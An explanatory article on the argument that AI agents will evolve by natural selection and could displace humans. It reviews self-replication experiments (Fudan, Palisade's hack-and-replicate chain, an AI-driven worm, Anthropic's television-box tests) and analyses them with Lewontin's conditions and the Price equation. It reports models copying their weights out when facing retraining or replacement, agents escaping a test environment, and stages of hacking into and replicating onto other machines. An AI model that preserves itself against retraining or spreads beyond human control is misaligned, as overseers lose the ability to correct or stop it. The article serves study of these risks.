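# Evolutionary competition among AI agents and the displacement of other life

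## The argument and the evolutionary ideas it uses

An AI agent is a program, today usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions: it runs code, sends messages, places orders. Several biologists and AI researchers argue that populations of such agents will evolve by natural selection, much as living things do, and that the agents which come out of this process could push aside humans and other species. Because the argument concerns populations, it does not depend on any single system becoming superintelligent or wishing anybody harm. It has five premises:

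1. AI agents meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection, or soon will.
2. Selection will outweigh human design, so that the agents which end up common are the ones that spread best, whatever their makers intended.
3. Selection favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent.
4. AI populations change far faster than living ones.
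5. AI agents and living things draw on the same resources, and competition for those resources will displace humans and other species.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) gave the fullest version of the argument before 2026. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, defends all five premises. He spends little time on whether AI agents can evolve, because he thinks almost any realistic course of AI development meets the conditions for evolution. He concentrates on the claims that selection will outweigh design and that it will favour selfishness. He argues that firms and armies that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that hold back, and that the people nominally in charge will end up approving whatever keeps them competitive. He imagines one company that tells its agent not to break the law and a rival that tells its agent not to get caught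 breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better over many tasks, and more people will copy it. He argues that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. He expects the outcome to resemble the arrival of an invasive species, with humans as a "displaced, second-class species".

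Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made the argument again in *PNAS* in April 2026. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists in Budapest, and Steels is an AI and robotics researcher in Brussels. They write about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They present the first premise as a forecast (such systems "may soon emerge") and the second as conditional. In their breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control the copying. In their ecosystem scenario, whatever spreads in an open environment succeeds, and human control erodes. They expect selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as it has even in very simple digital systems.

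They also give a reason to expect the breeder to lose control. A press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, compares the problem with antibiotic resistance: unless control over reproduction is perfect, selection most strongly favors whatever escapes that control. The release also covers the two remaining premises. Evolving AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, whereas organisms must wait for useful mutations. And because AI systems and people share resources, an efficient self-replicator would "sooner or later" divert some that humans need to survive. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the April paper gives cyanobacteria as a precedent for the threat to other life. Their photosynthesis transformed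 the atmosphere and, with no intention behind it, made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms.

### Where the idea came from

The English writer Samuel Butler raised this idea in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. Then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, he sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from simple tools such as the lever and was improving far faster than animals or plants ever had. He predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, useful and probably well kept but no longer in charge. He proposed destroying every machine at once, though it is hard to tell how serious he was.

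In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler addressed the difficulty that machines do not breed. He observed that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. People might help machines reproduce in the same way. Much of the present debate is about whether copying by humans is enough for machines to evolve.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that a machine could in principle reproduce without outside help. His design had a constructor, which builds whatever a coded description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it. Given a description of the whole machine, the constructor builds a second one, which receives a copy of the description and can then reproduce in the same way. If an error in the description leaves the copying machinery intact, the offspring inherits the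 change and can pass it on. An artificial system can therefore have heritable variation. Von Neumann worked out this scheme before the structure of DNA was known, and Arthur Burks completed and published the work in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, contributed the idea of competition. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and looked forward to their inheriting the world. A bleaker passage on economics in his later book *Robot* (1999) contains more or less the whole of the fifth premise. In it, robot industries in a completely free market compete for matter, energy and space, and bid up their prices until humans cannot afford to live.

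Hendrycks added an explicit test for whether selection applies, and a different picture of the danger from the one then common among people worried about AI. He describes the older accounts as featuring a single system in a leading laboratory that pursues one goal to the extreme because its training went wrong. In his account, many agents from many developers compete in the open, and evolutionary pressure gradually erodes human influence, even without a flaw in training. Hendrycks claims that this makes the risk a question of degree rather than speculation, because selection must operate wherever its conditions hold.

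Müller and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion from biology. Szathmáry had written *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) with John Maynard Smith, about the rare events that change what evolves or how information passes from one generation to the next, such as the origin of many-celled organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years. The April paper suggests that evolvable AI could be another. After the philosopher Maarten Boudry responded to it in *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry pointed to Hendrycks in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) as an AI specialist whose "intuition" had converged with their own.

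### Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when inherited variants leave different numbers of copies. A variant's fitness is the number of copies or successors it leaves compared with its rivals. Neither definition mentions genes, and Darwin described natural selection decades before biologists worked out the role of DNA in heredity.

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for a population to evolve by natural selection. Its members must vary, they must pass on their variations, and the variants must propagate at different rates. Hendrycks applies these conditions to organisms, scientific theories, languages and car designs, and then to AI agents.

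Variation is the easiest to find. An agent consists of weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and a scaffold (the program, prompts, notes and tools around the model that let it act). A company that adapts a general model to its own business may change the weights by training the model further, or may change only the scaffold by writing new instructions and granting new permissions. Either way, its agent now differs from other companies' agents. Hendrycks expects agents to differ also in their goals and in the rules that limit how they may pursue them.

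Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention, takes several forms. The most exact is copying the files, which gives the new agent the same weights, prompts and tools as the old one, whereas a human child gets only half of each parent's genome. Developers also build new versions by modifying old ones, and agents can imitate other agents. Hendrycks argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because the laboratory reuses the architecture, data and training environments that worked last time. For retention, he requires only that each generation resemble the one before it.

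Some agents get more use than others, so they propagate at different rates. Accuracy and low cost help an agent spread. Hendrycks says an agent might also spread by being good at seeming useful, or by becoming so entangled in a firm's daily operations that nobody wants to switch it off.

In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires that the trait itself help to cause the difference in propagation. If agents with a blue logo spread faster because the firm behind them has the largest sales force, blue logos become common without being selected for. Likewise, to show that selection favours deceptiveness or weak rules, one has to show that agents spread *because* they have them. The stricter version also requires that copies keep the trait without systematically drifting away from it.

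If the conditions hold, the remaining question is how strong the selection will be. Hendrycks thinks it will be strong if AI systems adapt quickly, there are many different ones, and economic or international competition is intense.

### Two kinds of reproduction

The word "reproduction" covers two processes in this literature, and some apparent disagreements come from running them together.

One is adoption, in which people choose a product and their choice leads to more copies of it. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Chrome spread because users downloaded it, and Internet Explorer dwindled because they stopped. Microsoft then built its next browser, Edge, on the technology underlying Chrome, so Chrome's information spread even through its rival, although no browser did any copying itself. Demand and budgets limit growth here, and the traits that succeed are those that attract buyers.

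The other is self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. It can multiply this way even if nobody likes it. The hardware it can reach limits its spread, and the useful traits are different, such as skill at getting into computers, paying for them, or avoiding deletion.

In intermediate cases, a human still makes the decision but the agent influences it. For example, an agent that persuades its operator that an off-switch would make it less reliable has improved its chances of survival without copying any files.

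Most of Hendrycks's argument requires only that people adopt AI agents, not that the agents copy themselves. He can therefore say that AI agents straightforwardly meet Lewontin's conditions, and Open Forum can say that they already do, because people copy models, the models differ, and some variants are reused more than others. Müller and colleagues also count human-controlled copying as evolution, classing it as breeding. In their reply, they argue that breeding can go wrong because testers judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss a rare catastrophic failure. But their worst case starts when agents replicate on their own, with heritable variation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to the April paper, accordingly list replication as a separate element alongside heredity, variation and selection. Under this stricter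 list, whether agents can copy themselves matters a good deal. The Brighter Side of News reports that the April paper held that no known agent was capable of full self-replication; by July the same authors were citing tests in which AI systems had done some version of it.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks leans on a piece of mathematics to justify carrying Darwin's logic beyond biology. The American theorist George Price published it in 1970, and it contains no reference to genes. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

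$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait of individual $i$, $w_i$ is the number of copies it leaves, and $\Delta z_i$ is the average difference in the trait between those copies and their parent. A bar and E both mark a population average. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of transmission, meaning any change in the trait between parent and copy.

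In an invented example, half of 1,000 agents have weak rules against misconduct ($z = 1$) and half have strict ones ($z = 0$). Agents with weak rules leave an average of 1.2 copies each, and agents with strict rules leave 1.0. The next generation has 600 agents with weak rules and 500 with strict ones, so the share with weak rules rises from 50% to 600/1,100, or 54.5%.

The equation gives the same answer. Average fitness is 1.1. The covariance is the average of $w$ times $z$ (0.6) minus the product of their averages (1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55), which is 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. Every copy keeps its parent's rules, so the second term is zero. The result does not depend on the population growing from 1,000 to 1,100. If there were hardware for only 1,000 agents and the surplus disappeared at random, the expected share would still be 54.5%.

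The pace of change depends on how much the population varies. With the same advantage, a 10% minority of agents with weak rules grows only to 11.8% in one generation, because most of the population is alike. Hendrycks cites a related theorem by the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, which says that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation available.

Transmission can outweigh selection. If, in the half-and-half population, developers restore strict rules in one of every ten copies that come from weak-ruled parents, 60 of the 600 copies become strict. That leaves 540 weak-ruled agents out of 1,100, or 49.1%. Selection still adds 4.5 percentage points to the weak-ruled share, but transmission subtracts 5.5, so the share falls slightly even though weak-ruled agents leave more copies. The break-even rate in this population is one repair in twelve. If adapting an agent to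 a new task instead tends to loosen its rules, the second term is positive, and weak rules can spread without giving any agent an advantage.

The equation holds for any population in which successors can be traced to their predecessors, so only evidence about real agents can establish whether those with weak rules average 1.2 copies or 0.8. The equation does make the second premise easier to state. Developers can change the selection term by choosing which agents to copy, and the transmission term by changing what the copies inherit. The premise that selection will outweigh design means that competition will dictate which agents developers copy, and that developers will repair the copies too seldom to compensate.

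## How AI agents copy themselves and what the copies inherit

An AI agent can be copied in more than one way because it has separable parts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if, without human supervision, it puts its model weights, its application code and the software that runs them onto another machine and produces a complete working replica. An agent that copied only its scaffold would fail this standard, but it could still meet Lewontin's conditions by spreading, varying and passing on its variations.

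### Weights and text files

Model weights are large files. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, had agents copy Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion weights. Its files take up about 119 gigabytes, and running it takes two H100s, data-centre chips that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller relative, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on one older chip for $1 to $2 an hour. Both are open-weight models, meaning that their developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, has published the weights for anyone to download. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, and OpenAI does not publish those of its leading GPT models. Other people's programs use those models through an API, a paid connection that carries requests in and answers out.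 An agent built on Claude therefore cannot copy its own weights unless it first steals them.

A scaffold may be just text files holding instructions, notes and memories. Copying them takes seconds and hardly any computing power, because the new instance sends its requests to the same commercial model as the old one. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *personality self replicators*, gives such agents their name. One commenter there expects them to be "very r-selected", the biologist's term for species such as mice and dandelions that produce many offspring and invest little in each. The commenter argues that if a niche can support a few of these agents, they will fill it almost at once.

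These agents depend on a model run by another company, which can close their account. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic calls this type an "API-based replicator" and warns that it might steal people's credentials to keep running. A copy that carries its own model weights doesn't need an account, but it does need a machine powerful enough to run them.

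The two types also differ in what can evolve. When an agent copies its weights, the copy inherits any changes to them. For a personality self-replicator, the weights are part of the environment, much as a cell's machinery is part of a virus's environment. Only the text can vary between lineages, and if the provider updates its model, every lineage changes at the same time.

Some proposed designs pass on assets as well as files. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that treat every machine as disposable and survive as a lineage of instances, each handing its keys, policies and memory to the next. The lineage persists if it sets up new instances faster than anyone removes them:

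$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

A lineage of agents grows if it gains three instances a day and loses two. Agents can copy themselves without breaking into other systems. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents software agents that buy their own servers. A person sets up the first server, and the agents pass economic parameters to each server they create. The agents ran on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so the work does not show that they could earn enough to keep running in the real ones.

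### The stages of replication

An agent copies itself across a network in four stages. It gains access to another machine, installs its files there and starts the copy running. The copy then does the same to a further machine. All four stages must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. An agent that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested the stages of self-replication separately in a 2025 benchmark named RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new hardware and remaining there, according to a summary by Air and colleagues. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The institute's trends report of December 2025 put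 measured capability at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. The benchmark scores the stages as separate tasks, so 60% is not the chance of completing a replication.

### Tests up to 2025

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, could copy themselves. According to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, the researchers gave each model a Linux command line and told it to replicate. The model had to work out which files made it up, copy them, adjust the copies to run as a new instance, and check that the new instance answered. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. The agents sometimes hindered themselves by deciding that a technical problem called for a restart and shutting themselves down.

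The same group published a second study in March 2025. According to Air and colleagues, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of trials with a simple scaffold. They point out that this agent had direct access to the target machine, which means it skipped the first stage.

The Fudan researchers claimed that AI had crossed a "red line". *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* objects that the result did not meet the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation set by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It grants, however, that the system copied its weights and scaffold and adjusted its strategy after errors. The objection seems right, but the result still supports the more modest finding that, by the end of 2024, models anyone could download were able to make working copies of themselves when nothing stopped them.

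*SOCK*, a benchmark from September 2025, tried to grade replication by level, since copying a file within one machine is much easier and less worrying than copying it to a neighbouring one. Eight frontier models together succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. None got beyond level 2 on either of the benchmark's two scales.

### Palisade's complete chain

Air and colleagues combined the stages in May 2026. In their basic set-up, one machine held the agent and another ran a deliberately vulnerable website. The agent received a single prompt and no further help. To succeed, it had to take control of the second machine, copy a model and its scaffold there, and get the new copy answering requests. The researchers ran over 1,000 experiments. The table gives the results for the basic set-up.

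| Model directing the run | Model it installed | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
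| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 made headlines, but Claude installed Qwen, so the copies inherited none of Claude's weights or skill. The figure therefore does not measure self-replication in the evolutionary sense. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B that went on to attack another machine would succeed at Qwen's own rate of 19%. The researchers included the Claude and GPT runs to estimate what open-weight models may manage once they catch up, and the design is reasonable for that purpose.

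Qwen3.6-27B therefore had the highest rate among models that really copied themselves, at 33%. That rate comes from only 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%.

When the newer Claude models failed to copy themselves, they had usually already broken into the target. Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 of its runs but produced only six working copies. Opus 4.6, three months newer, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. It improved almost entirely at installing the model and getting it to run, which is ordinary systems administration. A laboratory that trains its models to do such work better will also make them better at replication without intending to.

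The researchers also tested whether the copies could make copies. They saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and used it as the starting point for another attack. Among runs that did not end in refusal, 9% produced a working copy at the second machine in the chain and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

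Every target had a single flaw that was easy to exploit and no defensive software, and each stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also gave the agent its target's address. On the internet, an agent would have to find targets itself, and few servers have chips that could run such a model. Air and colleagues think finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

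### A worm that runs on its hosts

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released in June, describes a prototype computer worm, a type of malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Toronto, designed the worm to run an open-weight model on the machines it has taken over. It is self-sustaining in that those machines supply the computing power, so the attacker need not keep paying for it.

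A conventional worm exploits weaknesses that its author chose in advance, so patching them stops it. The Toronto worm generates an attack for each machine it targets. According to Scientific American, the researchers used a freely available model, which they have not named, and kept the prototype in an isolated virtual environment.

The prototype also makes up for the low success rate of individual attempts by repeating them. When a machine resists one replica, others try again, each reasoning afresh, until one gets through, according to the researchers quoted in *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026). Jack Clark, the newsletter's author and a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks people may have to release their own agents to hunt such worms.

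Differences in how replicas reason are a source of variation, but replicas don't inherit reasoning that each does afresh. A replica that happens to find a good approach benefits from it once, and its descendants will benefit only if it records what worked and the record is copied to them.

### Anthropic's tests on household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities. They wanted to know whether a model could run on cheap household electronics instead of powerful servers. The fullest press account is *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, in Tom's Hardware.

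Their hardware demonstration used 15 off-brand Android television boxes costing about $55 each. Google's open-weight model Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion weights, was too large for any single box. But a language model computes in layers, each working on the output of the one before, so the researchers could split the model across the boxes. Each box held two layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), or fewer than 20 words a minute.

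In another experiment, the researchers had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, try to install a model on nine types of hardware, ranging from small hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. It got a model running on eight of them. Ordinary malware lacks this skill, since its author has to prepare it for each kind of device.

For the spreading test, the researchers set up eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, directed the process and reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model that Anthropic tested completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The agents could ask a larger model for help, but the weaker ones didn't use that help well. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, reports that models with under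 30 billion weights could perform the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. Its files exceed a terabyte, far too much for a television box, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on each device. As Tom's Hardware concludes, a very large model can direct a simplified replication and small models can set themselves up, but nobody has shown a small model spreading on its own across consumer devices. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this in a passage that NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

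They describe the remaining gap as one between a floor, the smallest model capable enough to replicate, and a ceiling, the largest model that the devices can run. For now the floor is above the ceiling, so the devices can't run any model capable enough to replicate. To estimate when the two will cross, Anthropic extrapolated past gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It projected that a model of about 30 billion weights would reach the required level by the end of 2026.

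This forecast is weaker than the headlines suggested. It assumes that a general score predicts success at one specific task. The required level also comes from the simplified spreading test, in which the devices had no password or other authentication. A small model could reach that level by the forecast date and still fail against a device with a decent password. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Anthropic itself calls the results an upper bound on real-world success.

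It would also be slow. Based on the speed of the television boxes, Anthropic estimates that Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new host, and Gemma4-26B-A4B 71 to 150 hours. Palisade's agents, running on data-centre chips, needed 30 to 60 minutes for a whole replication. Even a large number of such devices would have little combined computing power. In Anthropic's example, a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a network of hacked devices that peaked at more than two million, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B at 15 devices per copy, but their combined output would match only about 40 H100 chips.

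According to TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo*, AI worms are still experiments, and nobody has observed one in the field.

### Notes from one generation to the next

The same Anthropic study also tested inheritance directly. Instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances, worked on the task, and left notes of their own. Digital Trends reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The model stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from the notes, which passed down earlier instances' debugging insights, according to ynet's *כמו וירוס* ("Like a Virus").

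Digital Trends compares this with the ideas of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who published his theory of evolution fifty years before Darwin's *Origin*. Lamarck thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life, so a giraffe that stretched for high leaves would have longer-necked young. Living things rarely do this through their genes. A blacksmith's work strengthens his arms, but his sperm don't carry the change. Similarly, von Neumann's self-reproducing machine doesn't pass on changes it has undergone since its construction unless its description was changed too. An agent that writes notes for its successor adds to its own description, so the successor starts with what its parent learned.

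Human culture is Lamarckian in much the same sense, since an apprentice learns what the master learned. But an agent can pass its notes to an exact copy of itself, so the reader has the same abilities and habits as the writer.

The rise from 45% to 84% can happen without natural selection. If each instance hands its notes to exactly one successor, no instance leaves more successors than any other, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the whole gain of 39 percentage points comes from the transmission term. Selection would play a part only if instances with better notes left more successors than instances with worse ones. Inherited learning makes agents better at whatever they are trying to do, such as installing software, but it is not by itself a reason to expect them to become selfish.

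Successors also inherit mistakes. If an agent writes a note blaming the wrong component for a crash, the note will mislead every later instance until one corrects it. How much agents can improve through this kind of inheritance depends on how long such errors last and whether the gains would continue beyond the fifth generation or level off.

Agents running at the same time can also leave notes for each other. Digital Trends reports that during a 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment left notes for other agents. Bacteria similarly pass genes to their neighbours, so a useful gene can spread through a population without its carrier having to reproduce.

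### What passes through the weights

Agents can also pass on learning through their weights. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, changes the weights, and every exact copy of the file carries the change. An adapter instead stores what was learned in a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanged base model. This leaves a parent with less data to copy, because it can pass on the adapter alone if its offspring can get the base model elsewhere. Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging the weights of two that they fine-tuned from the same base. The merged model has two parents and, like a child of sexual reproduction, may combine traits that arose in separate lines.

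Whether a copy inherits changes to the weights depends on where its files come from. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from its host. In some, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, it downloaded the published version from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. The outcome was the same here because the host's weights were the published ones. If the host had been running a fine-tuned version, a download would have discarded every change to the weights that its ancestors had accumulated. A lineage that downloads the published model at each step can evolve only in its scaffold.

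A less obvious way for a model to inherit traits is by training on another model's output. Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes experiments by researchers from Anthropic, the University of California, Berkeley, and the research group Truthful AI. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. More worrying traits, including signs of misalignment, passed on in the same way.

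Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to another instance of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and sometimes even closely related versions of one model did not pass traits to each other. Developers who filter training data to keep out an unwanted trait may therefore fail if the data come from a relative of the model they are training. They would then have less control over the transmission term of the Price equation than they think.

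People do nearly all of this fine-tuning and merging. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a possible exception. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues from six American universities reported in November 2026 that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Other researchers have yet to review or replicate the work, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session also started from the original weights, whereas evolution by such edits would require each generation to inherit the previous one's changes.

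### Objections to the tests

Sceptics point out that researchers explicitly told the Fudan models and Palisade's agents to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the measured ability rose twelvefold.

Air and colleagues list some contrary results. One group gave models access to a cluster of servers and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. In other experiments, frontier models that learned they were about to be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server. Researchers also fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. *Frontier AI Risk Management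 Framework in Practice* adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services. All these situations were contrived to provoke the behaviour, so the institute's finding that current models show little sign of a standing tendency to replicate largely holds.

This objection matters less than it appears to for an evolutionary argument, because the instruction to replicate is text that copies can easily inherit. In Palisade's chain from Canada to India, each agent copied the original prompt to the next machine along with the weights and the scaffold. One person typed the prompt once, and three generations of copies acted on it. A criminal or a military unit could deliberately do the same. Natural selection also acts on organisms that don't want offspring, such as dandelions.

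Weak targets are a more serious problem for the evidence. Palisade built its websites to be easy to hack, and Anthropic left its simulated devices open. Air and colleagues reply that models' hacking skills are improving separately and that their own contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. Household electronics also give some support for testing on easy targets, since Kimwolf was able to infect two million real devices. Still, an agent's fitness would depend on its success rate against machines that nobody meant to leave open, and tests on machines that experimenters left open provide little evidence about that rate.

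Another objection is that defenders would notice. Moving gigabytes of weights to a television box produces traffic that is unusual for such a device, and a model divided among many devices needs them to communicate constantly. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that a worm must trade stealth against speed, which favours the defender. Air and colleagues are less reassured about data centres, where large model files are normal traffic. Their agents used several methods of transfer and left each copy with a different configuration. A new copy could appear within the hour, whereas firms take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. Both views can be right, since they concern different places. The objection does not apply to a personality self-replicator, which has only a few text files to move.

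Ordinary worms already spread without AI, and they spread faster. A conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, as Tom's Hardware observes, while Anthropic's hypothetical replicator would spend days on a single machine. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called Palisade's system "a worm with a planner attached". Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, likewise considers the threat less novel than it seems.

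That is persuasive as a judgement about computer security in 2026, but the planner is the important addition for evolution. Copies of an ordinary worm run the program its author wrote, and once defenders patch the weakness it depends on, it stops until a person writes a new version. A worm with a planner can try something its author never thought of, and if it keeps notes, it can pass the discovery to its copies. Tom's Hardware suggests that a hybrid may be more practical, with conventional code doing the routine work and a model handling the unexpected. This design would keep much of the speed of conventional code while still allowing the worm to learn.

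### What selection would require

No test so far has shown sustained selection among free-living AI agents, meaning agents that replicate in an open environment with no human restarting or choosing them. Sustained selection would require a population to keep meeting Lewontin's conditions for many generations.

Even keeping a chain of copies going is hard. Palisade's success rates for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at successive machines were 19%, 9% and 6%. If every copy had one attempt, a chain would get through all three machines about once in a thousand tries. Qwen3.6-27B, at 33%, would need three attempts on average to leave one working successor, and more to also replace copies that defenders delete. Retrying, as the Toronto worm does, can compensate for low success rates, but only while there are enough suitable machines.

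Differences between copies are easier to find. Palisade's agents installed their copies in different places, with different start-up scripts and settings, and these choices carried over when a saved machine served as the next starting point. Some arrangements may well have made further copying easier. To find out whether selection would favour them, researchers would have to release several variants into the same closed network, let them run for dozens of generations, and count the descendants of each. The published experiments counted successful copies for each model and each machine in the chain but did not follow competing lineages.

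People copy AI agents all the time and choose between variants. Any selection on agents at present acts mostly through those choices.

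## Who does the selecting: developers, markets or the open environment

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario for AI evolution, in which people set the standard of success, from an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody does. According to The Brighter Side of News, they think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe.

Researchers already routinely breed prompts and programs. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve a language model's instructions by varying them, scoring the results and keeping the best. AutoML-Zero began with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. Researchers have also bred prompts that get a model to break its own rules, so the method can serve harmful aims too.

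For the ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues point to Tierra, a virtual world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Its short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no goal, but parasites still evolved. He could have switched Tierra off, which would not be possible with agents spreading across the internet.

Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving from breeding towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming benchmarks. Because the agents' job is coding, better agents are also better at modifying agents. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people still determine which agents leave offspring, because they chose the benchmarks.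 He seems right, but nobody judges each agent individually, so a variant that found a way to cheat on the benchmark would leave offspring until somebody noticed.

Markets and militaries fall in between. People choose every agent, but, as Hendrycks argues, competition limits what they can choose. A manager may prefer an agent that asks before doing anything doubtful, but have to give it up if a competitor's agent does the job without asking at half the price.

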